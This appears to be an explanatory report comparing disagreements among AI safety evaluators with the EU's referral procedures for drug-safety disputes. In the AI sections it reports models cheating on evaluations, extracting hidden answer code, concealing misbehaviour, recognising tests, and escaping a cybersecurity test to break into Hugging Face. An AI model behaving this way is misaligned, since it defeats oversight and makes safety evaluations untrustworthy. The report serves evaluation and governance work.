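# Resolving disagreement among independent evaluators about whether an AI model is dangerous

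## What AI evaluators judge and why they reach different answers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Several kinds of organisation, called evaluators, test or review these models before and after release and report on their dangers. They examine, for instance, whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it might do serious damage that nobody asked for. Two evaluators can examine the same model in the same month and report opposite conclusions, and the field has no settled procedure for deciding what to do when that happens.

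### Who evaluates, and what follows from a finding

Developers test their own models first. OpenAI does so under a policy it wrote, the Preparedness Framework, and describes outside tests as a supplement to that work. Anthropic publishes its own assessments as Risk Reports.

Governments have also set up institutes, the best known being the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Staff of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and of the EU AI Office contributed to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

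Independent organisations also evaluate models. METR, a nonprofit, takes no payment for its risk assessments. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models since March 2023. METR wrote twelve in partnership with developers and three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, without any company's involvement. Apollo Research specialises in deceptive behaviour by models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a pilot under which METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire became "embedded assessors" inside the company in November 2026. Commercial firms do this work too. EquiStamp builds and runs tests, and the consultancy Accenture evaluates for Anthropic, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains.

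A finding that a model is dangerous takes effect mainly through the developer's own rules. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the level "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have an outside evaluator check its controls and a board committee make sure that problems get fixed. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

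Findings also matter because they can influence debate about regulation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that some in the field called for new regulation when METR reported in November 2026 on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models.

### The basic terms

Evaluators ask both what an AI system can do and what it tends to do, and the two questions are easy to confuse. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally calls the first a capability and the second a propensity. For example, a model has the capability to write a working computer virus if it can do so when an expert pushes it hard enough. If it deletes files that nobody asked it to delete in two of every hundred office tasks, it has a propensity to do that.

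Capability and propensity also need different mathematics. Testers usually describe capability with a logistic curve, on which the chance of success at a task rises steadily as ability grows relative to difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that many propensities don't follow this curve, because too little or too much of a tendency can spoil the result. For example, an AI agent that trades for a client gambles the money away if it has no risk aversion and never places an order if it has too much. Both papers therefore give each task a lower and an upper bound, and a model is most likely to succeed when its propensity lies between them. A single propensity score thus depends heavily on the mix of situations in the test, so the same model can look reckless on one benchmark and timid on another.

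A report on a model's propensity can be more alarming than a report on its capability without contradicting it, and the reverse is also true. In mid-2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mainly for capability. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records a separate assessment of the same model for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing goals its operators do not share). Apollo could have raised serious concerns and METR few without their findings conflicting.

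Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by giving it a debugger and ten attempts at a problem instead of the single attempt a casual user would allow. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR showing that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results far more than differences between model versions did. The paper treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about a test configuration rather than the model.

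A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

A threshold is the level of evidence or ability at which a rule requires action, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. In orthodox risk management, an organisation sets its criteria before it analyses the risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Otherwise, it can change the threshold after seeing the result.

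Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model might notice that the company network it has entered contains no employees, and behave well as long as it treats the exercise as a test. This makes a clean record hard to interpret. METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with cheating and concealment of misbehaviour. It took the misbehaviour as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch worse, because the misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR added that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. Another evaluator could reasonably see the same incidents only as a bad sign.

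### Five sources of disagreement

Suppose two evaluators use the same simulated hospital to test whether a model called Larch can break into a hospital's computer network. The first assumes a hospital that locks an intruder out after one failure, so Larch gets one try per run, and it succeeds in 5% of runs. The second assumes a hospital where nobody is watching, and allows fifty tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The first evaluator reports "not dangerous" and the second reports "dangerous". Both tests are sensible, the arithmetic is correct, and the evaluators agree on how often a single try succeeds. Their answers differ because they assumed different numbers of tries.

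Here the evaluators disagree because they used different methods. Evaluators can also disagree because they test different versions of a model, have different evidence, apply different thresholds, or weigh errors differently.

Differences between versions of a model are the easiest to overlook. For its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final checkpoint and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. An evaluator who had only a version of Larch that refuses all hacking requests might record no break-ins. The timing of tests also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests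 of a final checkpoint could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. Disputes like these are easy to resolve if evaluators state in each report exactly which version they tested.

Independent evaluations can rest on different evidence. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers) and a wide range of non-public information.

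Even assessors inside the same company see different things. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo has six people there for four months, and they will also look at training and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. Pooling all the information would resolve some disagreements, but Anthropic says it cannot make everything relevant public, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

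On method, GPT-5.6 Sol supplies a better illustration than any invented model. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon: the length of software task, counted in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result therefore hung on what METR did with the cheating:

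| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR used one set of runs on one model and got figures that differ more than twentyfold, depending on how it treated attempts that exploited a bug. Exploiting a bug takes skill, so counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR regarded none of the three numbers as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores from OpenAI, and concluded that Sol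 did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. If three organisations had each chosen a different treatment and published only the resulting number, they would have appeared to disagree sharply about the model, even though their data were identical.

Evaluators can also agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether it does depends partly on who is attempting the harm. A state weapons programme already has the laboratories and specialists that a novice lacks, so the same model helps each in different ways. It also depends on the stage of the path. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the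 odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In another, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and mid-2025 models, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Two evaluators who accept both results will still disagree about the danger if one's threshold is a feasible written protocol and the other's is finished laboratory work.

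The last difference concerns the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *M* the harm from clearing a dangerous model, and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Clearing the model then has an expected cost of *pM*, and blocking it (1 − *p*)*F*. Blocking is the cheaper choice whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose both evaluators now put the probability that Larch is dangerous at 20%. If one thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 10% and Larch should not be released. If the other thinks the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50% and Larch can go on sale. More testing will settle their disagreement only if it moves that probability below 10% or above 50%. Developers tend to favor the higher cut-off because they lose sales when they block a harmless model, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls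 on other people. If evaluators differ over thresholds or over how bad each error is, they can share every file and repeat every test and still disagree, so someone has to choose between their views.

### Why drug regulation is a useful comparison

Drug regulators have been making such choices for decades, but a tablet contains the same molecule throughout a dispute, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. METR published reports on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between February 27 and November 19, 2025. The European dispute over one drug, the infusion fluid hydroxyethyl starch, lasted nine years. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to how quickly the models change. The comparison is still useful because disagreements between drug regulators are numerous and well documented. Anyone can look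 up which authority objected, what evidence it had and how the committee voted. The disputes also end, because in the European Union a procedure called a referral takes them to a single agency for an assessment and an EU-wide outcome, even if some countries still disagree.

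## How the European Union settles disputes between its drug regulators

There are two ways to license a medicine in the European Union. Under the centralised procedure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, grants one licence that holds in every member country. Under the national procedures, each country's regulator grants its own licence. A company that wants national licences in several countries asks one of them, the reference member state, to write an assessment, which the others are legally expected to accept. Regulators sometimes disagree about whether to accept it, or disagree years later, when one comes to think that a drug on sale does more harm than good.

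The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the committees that deal with these disagreements. Its Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) assesses the safety of medicines already on sale, and its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) weighs benefits against risks. A separate coordination group, the CMDh, has one representative from each country and handles medicines with national licences. The European Commission makes the decisions that bind countries and companies.

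### Four routes to a decision

How a dispute is handled depends on how the drug got its licence and how urgent the problem is. EMA's *Referral procedures* lists seven types of referral in current use, four of which cover most disagreements about whether a drug is too dangerous. One of the four, Article 20, comes from Regulation 726/2004, and the other three come from Directive 2001/83/EC.

| Route | Situation | Who starts it | Who assesses | Who settles it |
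|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | A concern about a drug or class of drugs that affects the interests of the whole Union | A country, the Commission or the company | PRAC for safety data, CHMP for quality or efficacy | The Commission, or the CMDh if a safety case involves only national licences and the group is unanimous |
| Article 107i | An urgent safety problem, for example when a country is considering a suspension | A country or the Commission | PRAC | As for safety cases under Article 31 |
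| Article 20 | A problem that affects only centrally licensed drugs | The Commission | PRAC, then CHMP, for safety data | The Commission |
| Article 29(4) | Countries disagree about a new national licence because of a potential serious risk to public health | The countries, after 60 days of failed talks in the CMDh | CHMP | The Commission |

If a safety problem affects a class of drugs, some licensed centrally and others nationally, the EMA reviews them all in a single Article 31 or 107i procedure. A company therefore can't get a separate and perhaps friendlier review for its own brand.

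### A safety referral, step by step

EMA's *Questions and answers* on Article 31 safety referrals sets out the longest version of the procedure. A company may ask for a referral, but only a country or the Commission can set the questions, so the company must first persuade one of them that the matter concerns the whole Union. Whoever starts the procedure notifies the EMA, the Commission and every country. The notification, which the EMA publishes, describes the safety concern and lists the questions the PRAC must answer. Everyone who takes part then answers the same questions, whereas AI evaluators who choose their own tests usually do not.

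The agency next identifies every product that the concern affects. Companies cannot opt out, and they share the cost of the procedure through a fee. If only one country has licensed the drug, that country deals with the problem itself, without a referral.

The chair of the PRAC appoints a rapporteur and one or more co-rapporteurs, committee members who assess the data and write the first report. At its first meeting on the case, the committee adopts a timetable and a list of questions for the companies. The companies generally have up to a month to answer, and this time doesn't count toward the procedure's deadline. Every committee member can read the answers in a shared repository. The committee can also ask for evidence from doctors, patients' organisations, national regulators and EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects.

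The timetable counts only the days on which the committee is working. The rapporteurs circulate their report on day 20, the other members comment by day 25, and the committee meets on day 30. At that meeting it either adopts a recommendation or sends out a second list of questions. The companies also receive the rapporteurs' report and may ask to respond in person. For a hard case, the PRAC can consult a group of outside specialists or hold a public hearing. If it decides to hold a public hearing, anyone with confidential data may ask to present it in private.

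The PRAC has 60 days to make its recommendation and can extend this to 150. It may recommend keeping the licence as it is, changing it, attaching conditions (such as a new safety study), suspending it or revoking it. Members try to reach a consensus and vote if they can't. The committee's rules of procedure require votes in favour from more than half of all members entitled to vote (18 in a committee of 35), so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Members who disagree with the majority set out their reasons, which the committee attaches to the recommendation along with the result of the vote.

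A company that disagrees with the recommendation has 15 days to request a re-examination, a second assessment within the same agency. It must send its detailed grounds within 60 days of receiving the recommendation, and the PRAC then has 60 days to reach a final view. The PRAC appoints a new rapporteur, but may consider only the points that the company raised and only data that existed at the time of the first assessment. The re-examination can therefore correct a misreading of the evidence, but it can't consider results from a new trial. Countries cannot request a re-examination, so a regulator that loses the vote has to rely on its written dissent and the later stages.

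If at least one of the drugs has a central licence, the PRAC's recommendation goes to the CHMP. If they all have national licences, it goes to the CMDh. Either body has 30 days to decide and may reject the recommendation, but it must then explain its scientific grounds in writing. If the CMDh is unanimous, the countries carry out the agreement on a set timetable and the Commission isn't involved. If it is divided, the majority's position goes to the Commission for a binding decision. A single dissenting country can therefore force the case to the Commission, but it can't block the decision there on its own.

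The Commission has 15 days to draft its decision. It may depart from the scientific opinion if it explains why. It then consults a standing committee of national governments, which can approve the draft only by a qualified majority of at least 55% of the countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Countries have 30 days to comply with the final decision.

A simple case can get through the scientific stages in about three and a half months. The slowest timetable, with one month-long pause, takes 330 days before the Commission begins, and an AI developer can replace its model more than once in that time. The 330 days consist of 150 for the assessment, 30 for the pause, 60 for the company to submit its grounds, 60 for the re-examination and 30 for the CHMP or CMDh.

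The faster routes save time by leaving out the second assessment, or re-examination. The urgent procedure under Article 107i has none, and EMA's *Questions and answers* on Article 20 safety procedures describes none. In those Article 20 procedures, the PRAC's recommendation goes to the CHMP within a week.

### Review by the courts

A company or a country normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. They can't usually challenge the committee's opinion by itself, because it is only a step towards the decision. The judges check whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons and avoided obvious errors in handling the evidence, but they don't repeat the scientific assessment.

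Courts can still overturn a decision under this limited review. In 2000 the Commission ordered countries to withdraw their licences for amfepramone, an appetite suppressant that had been on sale for decades. The General Court annulled the order in 2002 in a case brought by the manufacturer Artegodan. It held that the Commission had no power to issue the order, and that a new consensus among doctors about how to judge such drugs could not justify withdrawal without new data on the drug. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2003, but only on the ground that the Commission lacked the power. Neither court decided whether amfepramone was safe enough to sell.

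### When one country acts alone: Diane-35

A regulator that believes people are in immediate danger may suspend a drug on its own territory without waiting for the EU-wide decision. It must give the Commission, the EMA and the other countries its reasons by the next working day, and the suspension lasts only until that decision is made.

A regulator can act alone to protect its own population quickly, but this triggers a review in which the other countries vote on whether it was right. If a country suspends a centrally licensed drug on its own initiative, the Commission must immediately open an Article 20 procedure, EMA explains. For nationally licensed drugs, a country must start the urgent procedure earlier, when it is only considering a suspension on safety grounds. Until July 2012, the equivalent procedure began only after a country had changed, suspended or revoked a licence, according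 to EMA.

On January 30, 2013, the French medicines agency, ANSM, announced that it would suspend Bayer's Diane-35 and its generic copies within three months. The drug combines the hormones cyproterone acetate and ethinylestradiol. It was licensed for acne, but it also prevents pregnancy, and French doctors widely prescribed it as a contraceptive. ANSM attributed four deaths over 25 years to blood clots linked to the drug. It also considered the drug's effect on acne modest and noted that other treatments were available.

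France's plan triggered an Article 107i procedure, and the PRAC began its review in February. In May it concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks for a narrower group of patients: women of reproductive age with moderate to severe acne linked to sensitivity to male hormones, or with excessive hair growth. The PRAC said women with acne should take the drug only after other treatments, such as creams and antibiotics, had failed. It also said they should not combine the drug with another hormonal contraceptive, because the extra oestrogen would raise the risk of clots.

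The CMDh endorsed this on May 30 by a majority. Because the vote was not unanimous, the case went to the Commission, which issued a binding decision on July 25, just under six months after the French announcement. France had to lift its suspension, which had been in force since May, and Diane-35 returned to French pharmacies in January 2014.

The risk of clots was already well known, so the dispute was mainly about what to do about misuse. ANSM was responding to the situation in France, where many women took Diane-35, an acne drug, as their regular contraceptive. The PRAC assumed that clearer instructions would confine the drug to patients who needed it. Both positions are reasonable, and which is better depends on whether doctors follow instructions, which testing the drug can't show. The review still led countries across the EU to tighten the drug's conditions of use, including those that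 had never considered suspending it.

### When two committees disagree: strontium ranelate

Strontium ranelate is a drug for osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones fragile. The French company Servier sold it under a central licence as Protelos and Osseor. In trials with about 7,500 women past the menopause, 1.7% of those who took the drug had a heart attack, compared with 1.1% of those on a placebo. In April 2013 the EMA restricted the drug to people with severe osteoporosis and no history of heart disease or similar conditions. The Commission then opened an Article 20 procedure for a fuller review.

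On January 10, 2014, the PRAC's recommendation to suspend the drug became public. The committee had compared harms and benefits per 1,000 patient-years (for example, 1,000 people who each take the drug for one year):

| Effect compared with placebo | Cases per 1,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| Extra serious heart problems, including heart attacks | 4 |
| Extra blood clots or blocked blood vessels | 4 |
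| New spinal fractures prevented | 15 |
| Other fractures prevented | 5 |
| Hip fractures prevented | 0.4 |

The drug prevented about 20 fractures for every 8 serious events it caused, but the PRAC didn't treat the two as equal. Many spinal fractures cause few symptoms, whereas a heart attack can kill, and the drug prevented very few hip fractures, which do the most to disable older people. The committee also doubted that the restrictions of 2013 would work in practice, because people take the drug for years and an elderly patient whose heart is healthy at the start may develop heart problems later.

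Six weeks later, on February 21, the agency announced that the CHMP had decided to keep the drug on sale. The CHMP agreed with the PRAC's overall assessment of the risks, but it gave more weight to patients who could not take any other osteoporosis drug, and it thought regular checks would protect them well enough. It limited strontium ranelate to those patients, asked doctors to check each patient's heart and circulation every six to twelve months, and told them to stop treatment if problems appeared. The Commission made the decision binding in April 2014. Servier stopped selling the drug in 2017 because few patients were still taking it.

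The two committees belonged to the same agency and had the same file, but they disagreed about how well doctors would monitor their patients and how much the drug was worth to people with no alternative. The law settled the dispute by ranking the CHMP above the PRAC. The PRAC makes a recommendation, but in a case like this the CHMP gives the opinion that goes to the Commission. That ranking makes sense if the committee that weighs benefits should make the final scientific judgment, but it also means that committee can overrule specialists in drug harms while accepting all their figures.

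A binding decision doesn't always end a dispute permanently, as the hydroxyethyl starch case shows, but it gives every country the same instruction at the same time, even when the experts still disagree.

### What the new pharmaceutical law changes

On November 25, 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to a new regulation and a new directive that reform EU pharmaceutical law. Both enter into force on December 23, 2026. Most of their provisions apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an announcement by a research network for children's medicines. The new directive repeals Directive 2001/83/EC, according to InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026), so the article numbers in the table of routes will go out of use.

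The compromise text of the directive, which the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026, keeps the basic design of the safety procedures. The PRAC still has 60 days in an urgent case, and the CHMP or CMDh has 30. Dissenting members still put their reasons on record, and a country may still suspend a drug at once if it explains why by the next working day. The main change for safety disputes is that a company can no longer start a referral in the Union's interest itself and can only ask a country or the Commission to do so. The effect is limited because companies already need one of them to frame the question.

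The procedure for licensing disputes changes more. At present, if the CMDh can't agree within 60 days whether to license a drug, the case goes to the CHMP for a scientific opinion. Under the compromise text, the CMDh's majority position goes straight to the Commission, with a description of every dissenting position. The CHMP assesses the drug only if the Commission involves it, either on its own initiative or on the CMDh's recommendation.

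That should shorten disputes, but a country in the minority loses its automatic second hearing before a scientific committee. The loss may matter little, because national authorities nominate most of the CHMP's members as well as their representatives in the CMDh, so a second hearing often means that the same agencies consider the same file again. But CHMP members are there to give a scientific judgement, while CMDh members speak for their countries. Under the compromise text, the Commission may also send a case back for further work if a country raises an important new scientific question that the opinion didn't address.

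The CHMP's membership will change too. The Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the compromise text of the accompanying regulation, provides for representatives of patients and health professionals on the CHMP as well as the PRAC. In a dispute like the one over strontium ranelate, the committee that gives the final scientific opinion would then hear from people who live with the disease or treat it.

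### What the public record contains

When an Article 31 safety referral opens, EMA publishes the notification, the list of questions, the timetable and a list of the drugs involved. EMA says the PRAC's assessment report follows about a week after the Commission's decision or the CMDh's unanimous agreement. The CHMP's opinion appears within four weeks of the Commission's decision, and a unanimous CMDh position within eight weeks of its adoption. These documents include the result of the vote, the grounds for the majority's view and the dissenters' signed reasons. If the CHMP or CMDh departed from the PRAC's recommendation, they also include the reasons for doing so.

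Much of how regulators resolve disagreements is still hidden from the public. The full reports come out only after the dispute is over, so outsiders can't check the reasoning while it might still affect the result. The agency doesn't routinely publish the rapporteurs' first report or other members' written comments on it, which would show who changed their mind and why. The companies do receive the rapporteurs' report, generally with other companies' data unredacted. The agency publishes minutes of committee meetings, but these summarise outcomes, omit confidential material and don't record the debate speaker by speaker.

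A unanimous vote is particularly hard to interpret because members explain their position in writing only if they vote against the result. If ten members began with serious doubts but accepted a compromise on the last day, the published recommendation would look much the same as if nobody had objected. Counting dissents therefore understates how often regulators disagree.

The documents also rarely show who was right. If regulators suspend a drug, patients stop taking it and no one learns how many it would have harmed. If they restrict it, as they did with strontium ranelate, the patients who continue are healthier and monitored more closely than those in the original trials. A low rate of heart attacks among them would therefore not prove that the PRAC was wrong to recommend suspension.

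## Hydroxyethyl starch: nine years of conflicting decisions

When a patient loses a lot of blood, blood pressure falls and the organs run short of oxygen. Doctors then drip fluid into a vein to restore the lost volume. They usually start with a crystalloid, a salt solution such as saline, but its small molecules soon leak out of the blood vessels. Hydroxyethyl starch (HES) is a colloid, the other main type of fluid. Its large molecules stay in the bloodstream longer, so the patient needs less fluid. Hospitals began to use HES in the 1960s, and by 2010 companies had registered more than 60 HES products in Europe, according to *Starch Wars*, a history of the dispute (Adamik and Yozova, 2019).

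The large molecules can also do harm. The body cannot break them down once they leave the blood, and they build up in the kidneys, where they make cells swell and work badly. They also weaken blood clots. Regulators came to fear that HES was causing kidney failure and death, which doctors give fluid to prevent.

The EU twice kept HES on sale after the PRAC recommended suspending it and then suspended it in 2022. Every HES product had national licences, so the PRAC's advice went to the CMDh.

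### The trials behind the dispute

Researchers compared HES with other fluids in five large or influential trials:

| Trial | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISEP (2008) | 537 with sepsis, in Germany | Older, concentrated HES against a crystalloid | More kidney injury and more dialysis with HES |
| 6S (2012) | 798 with severe sepsis, in Scandinavia | Newer HES against a crystalloid | More dialysis and more deaths within 90 days with HES |
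| CHEST (2012) | 7,000 in intensive care, in Australia and New Zealand | Newer HES against saline | Dialysis 7.0% with HES, 5.8% with saline; no significant difference in deaths |
| CRYSTMAS (2012) | 196 with severe sepsis, in France and Germany | Newer HES against saline | No difference in kidney injury or deaths |
| CRISTAL (2013) | 2,857 in intensive care with a sudden loss of blood volume, in France, Belgium, North Africa and Canada | Any colloid against any crystalloid | No significant difference in deaths at 28 days; fewer deaths with colloids at 90 days |

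Most of the evidence of harm from hydroxyethyl starch (HES) came from patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In CHEST, the largest trial, 18.0% of patients on HES and 17.0% of those on saline died within 90 days (Myburgh, Finfer, Bellomo and colleagues, 2012, *Hydroxyethyl starch or saline for fluid resuscitation in intensive care*).

Defenders of HES had serious objections to these trials. Doctors in VISEP gave many patients more than the permitted dose, although patients who received the recommended dose also needed dialysis more often. In CHEST, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of dialysis ran from 1.00 (no difference) to 1.45. Adamik and Yozova count this as a higher need for dialysis. *Safety and efficacy of 6% hydroxyethyl starch in patients undergoing major surgery* (Buhre, Díaz-Cambronero and colleagues, 2026) calls it marginal and nonsignificant,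 and points out that milder kidney injury was less common with HES in that trial.

The most important objection was that patients could enter VISEP, 6S and CHEST many hours after reaching intensive care, when earlier treatment might already have restored their blood volume. They would then have borne the risks of HES without needing it. CRISTAL enrolled patients as soon as they needed fluid, and those patients did better on colloids. But it was weak evidence for HES in particular, because the trial ran for nine years, doctors knew which fluid they were giving, and only 70% of the colloid group received HES.

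Fraud had also distorted the earlier literature. Between 2009 and 2013, investigators uncovered misconduct by Joachim Boldt, a prominent German anaesthetist and defender of HES. Journals retracted more than 90 of his papers because of fabricated data or missing ethical approval. One meta-analysis, which pooled many trials, had found no link between HES and death. When researchers removed seven of Boldt's studies, the remaining trials showed significantly higher risks of death and kidney injury from HES.

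### 2013: two reviews, two answers

In November 2012 Germany asked for a review, which the PRAC carried out under Article 31. Experts at a meeting in April 2013 unanimously recommended suspension, according to Perner, Reinhart and Finfer, intensive care researchers who had worked on trials of HES. On June 13 the PRAC recommended suspending every HES product in the EU because it judged that the risks outweighed the benefits. Several makers, including Fresenius Kabi and B. Braun, requested a re-examination.

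On June 27, before the result was known, the UK regulator, the MHRA, started an urgent procedure under Article 107i, according to EMA's *Assessment report for solutions for infusion containing hydroxyethyl starch* (2013). The MHRA also banned HES and told hospitals to return their stocks. Two groups within the PRAC were now reviewing the same products in parallel.

Both finished in October 2013 and reached opposite conclusions. The re-examination group, limited to the original evidence, again recommended suspension. The urgent procedure had no such limit, and its reviewers looked at further studies of surgical and trauma patients. In those studies, HES briefly improved blood pressure and circulation, and patients needed less fluid and fewer transfusions. Some studies also suggested that the risks of kidney injury and death were lower in these patients than in people with sepsis.

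The PRAC based its final position on the urgent review. The committee kept HES on sale for patients with sudden blood loss when crystalloids alone were not enough, and prohibited its use in people with sepsis, burns or critical illness. Doctors also had to keep to a maximum dose and monitor the patient's kidneys for 90 days.

New facts and a different patient group produced this reversal, and the patient group probably mattered more. Most of the new studies measured short-term effects rather than survival. The PRAC kept its view on sepsis but decided that findings from septic patients did not settle the question for patients bleeding during surgery. In a 2014 open letter, 70 intensive care researchers asked what evidence showed that starch would not damage bleeding patients' kidneys in the same way. The PRAC had only limited evidence on that point, and it required the makers to run trials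 in surgery and trauma.

Fourteen of the PRAC's 33 members voted against the final position. The CMDh endorsed it, and the Commission made it binding. The British regulator had tried to get HES off the market, but the second procedure it started allowed the PRAC to consider the evidence that kept HES on sale.

There are good reasons for either rule on evidence. If a company could add new studies during every re-examination, it could delay a decision for years. If reviewers must ignore new studies, they may confirm a decision they know is out of date. The same choice would arise if an AI developer challenged an evaluator's finding after running new tests. A second evaluator could check the original finding or judge the model on everything now known, and the answers might differ.

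The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also kept HES on sale and added a prominent warning in November 2013. It put particular weight on 6S and CRYSTMAS, while the EMA emphasised 6S, CHEST and VISEP.

### 2018: a recommendation accepted, returned and rejected

The 2013 compromise depended on doctors keeping HES away from the patients it was most likely to harm. The PRAC therefore required the makers to study how hospitals used it. Two studies covering 11 countries reached regulators in 2017 and showed widespread breaches of these restrictions. About 9% of the patients who received HES were critically ill, 5–8% had impaired kidneys and 3–4% had sepsis, according to EMA's *Scientific conclusions and CMDh’s detailed explanation on the scientific grounds for differences*. EU hospitals gave HES to an estimated 1.5 to 2 million people a year. If the sepsis figures held across the EU, doctors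 were giving HES to between 45,000 and 80,000 septic patients a year who were not supposed to receive it.

On October 17, 2017, Sweden started a new urgent procedure. In January 2018 the PRAC recommended suspension, and on January 24 the CMDh agreed by a majority. New facts about how doctors were using the drug led to this reversal. The PRAC found that the evidence on the drug's risks had not changed since 2013, but that the restrictions meant to contain those risks had failed.

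Nineteen European anaesthesia societies complained that the questionnaires in the studies of hospital use let doctors choose dehydration or overhydration as the reason for giving HES, but not low blood volume, the condition that HES treats. They also said it was unclear whether some patients had developed sepsis only after receiving HES. The missing option could have made correct use look like a breach, so it casts doubt on the highest estimate, that up to 77% of use broke the rules. It does not explain why so many patients had impaired kidneys or were critically ill. The PRAC acknowledged that the studies might have misclassified some patients, but considered their main results reliable.

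The PRAC's argument rested on the balance between two groups of patients. Let *q* be the share of recipients who should never have received HES, *h* the average harm to each of them, and *b* the average benefit to each of the others. In this simplified model, HES does more harm than good overall when

*qh* > (1 − *q*)*b*.

If a tenth of the patients given HES should not have received it, the drug does more harm than good once the average harm to them is more than nine times the average benefit to the other recipients. The PRAC thought this benefit was modest, because HES reduced the amount of fluid patients needed but had not been shown to improve survival. The harm from even a fairly small amount of misuse could then outweigh the benefits. The makers objected that doctors' misuse of a drug was not a sufficient reason to withdraw it.

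The January agreement still needed a Commission decision. Some national governments raised new technical questions in the standing committee, and in April the Commission sent the case back to the EMA, asking whether suspension would leave patients without a treatment they needed and whether further restrictions could work.

Fifteen EU countries and Norway expected no unmet medical need, while eight EU countries said HES met a need on their territory. In May the PRAC rejected the eight countries' case. It said most of their arguments concerned uses outside the licence or benefits without good evidence. It also doubted that more warnings or training would help, because some doctors were breaking the rules deliberately. In addition, a patient who properly received HES for bleeding might become septic or critically ill soon afterwards, and doctors could not identify those patients in advance.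 The PRAC therefore recommended suspension again.

In June the CMDh declined to follow the recommendation. It argued that some of the need for HES was in authorised uses and deserved weight even if rare. It also thought that makers could supply only accredited hospitals whose staff had completed training, and that its members were well placed to judge this because they knew their own health systems. It saw too little evidence that many doctors were breaking the rules on purpose. Doctors had generally followed the limits on dose and duration, and use of HES had fallen in most countries, so the CMDh concluded that earlier warnings had done some good.

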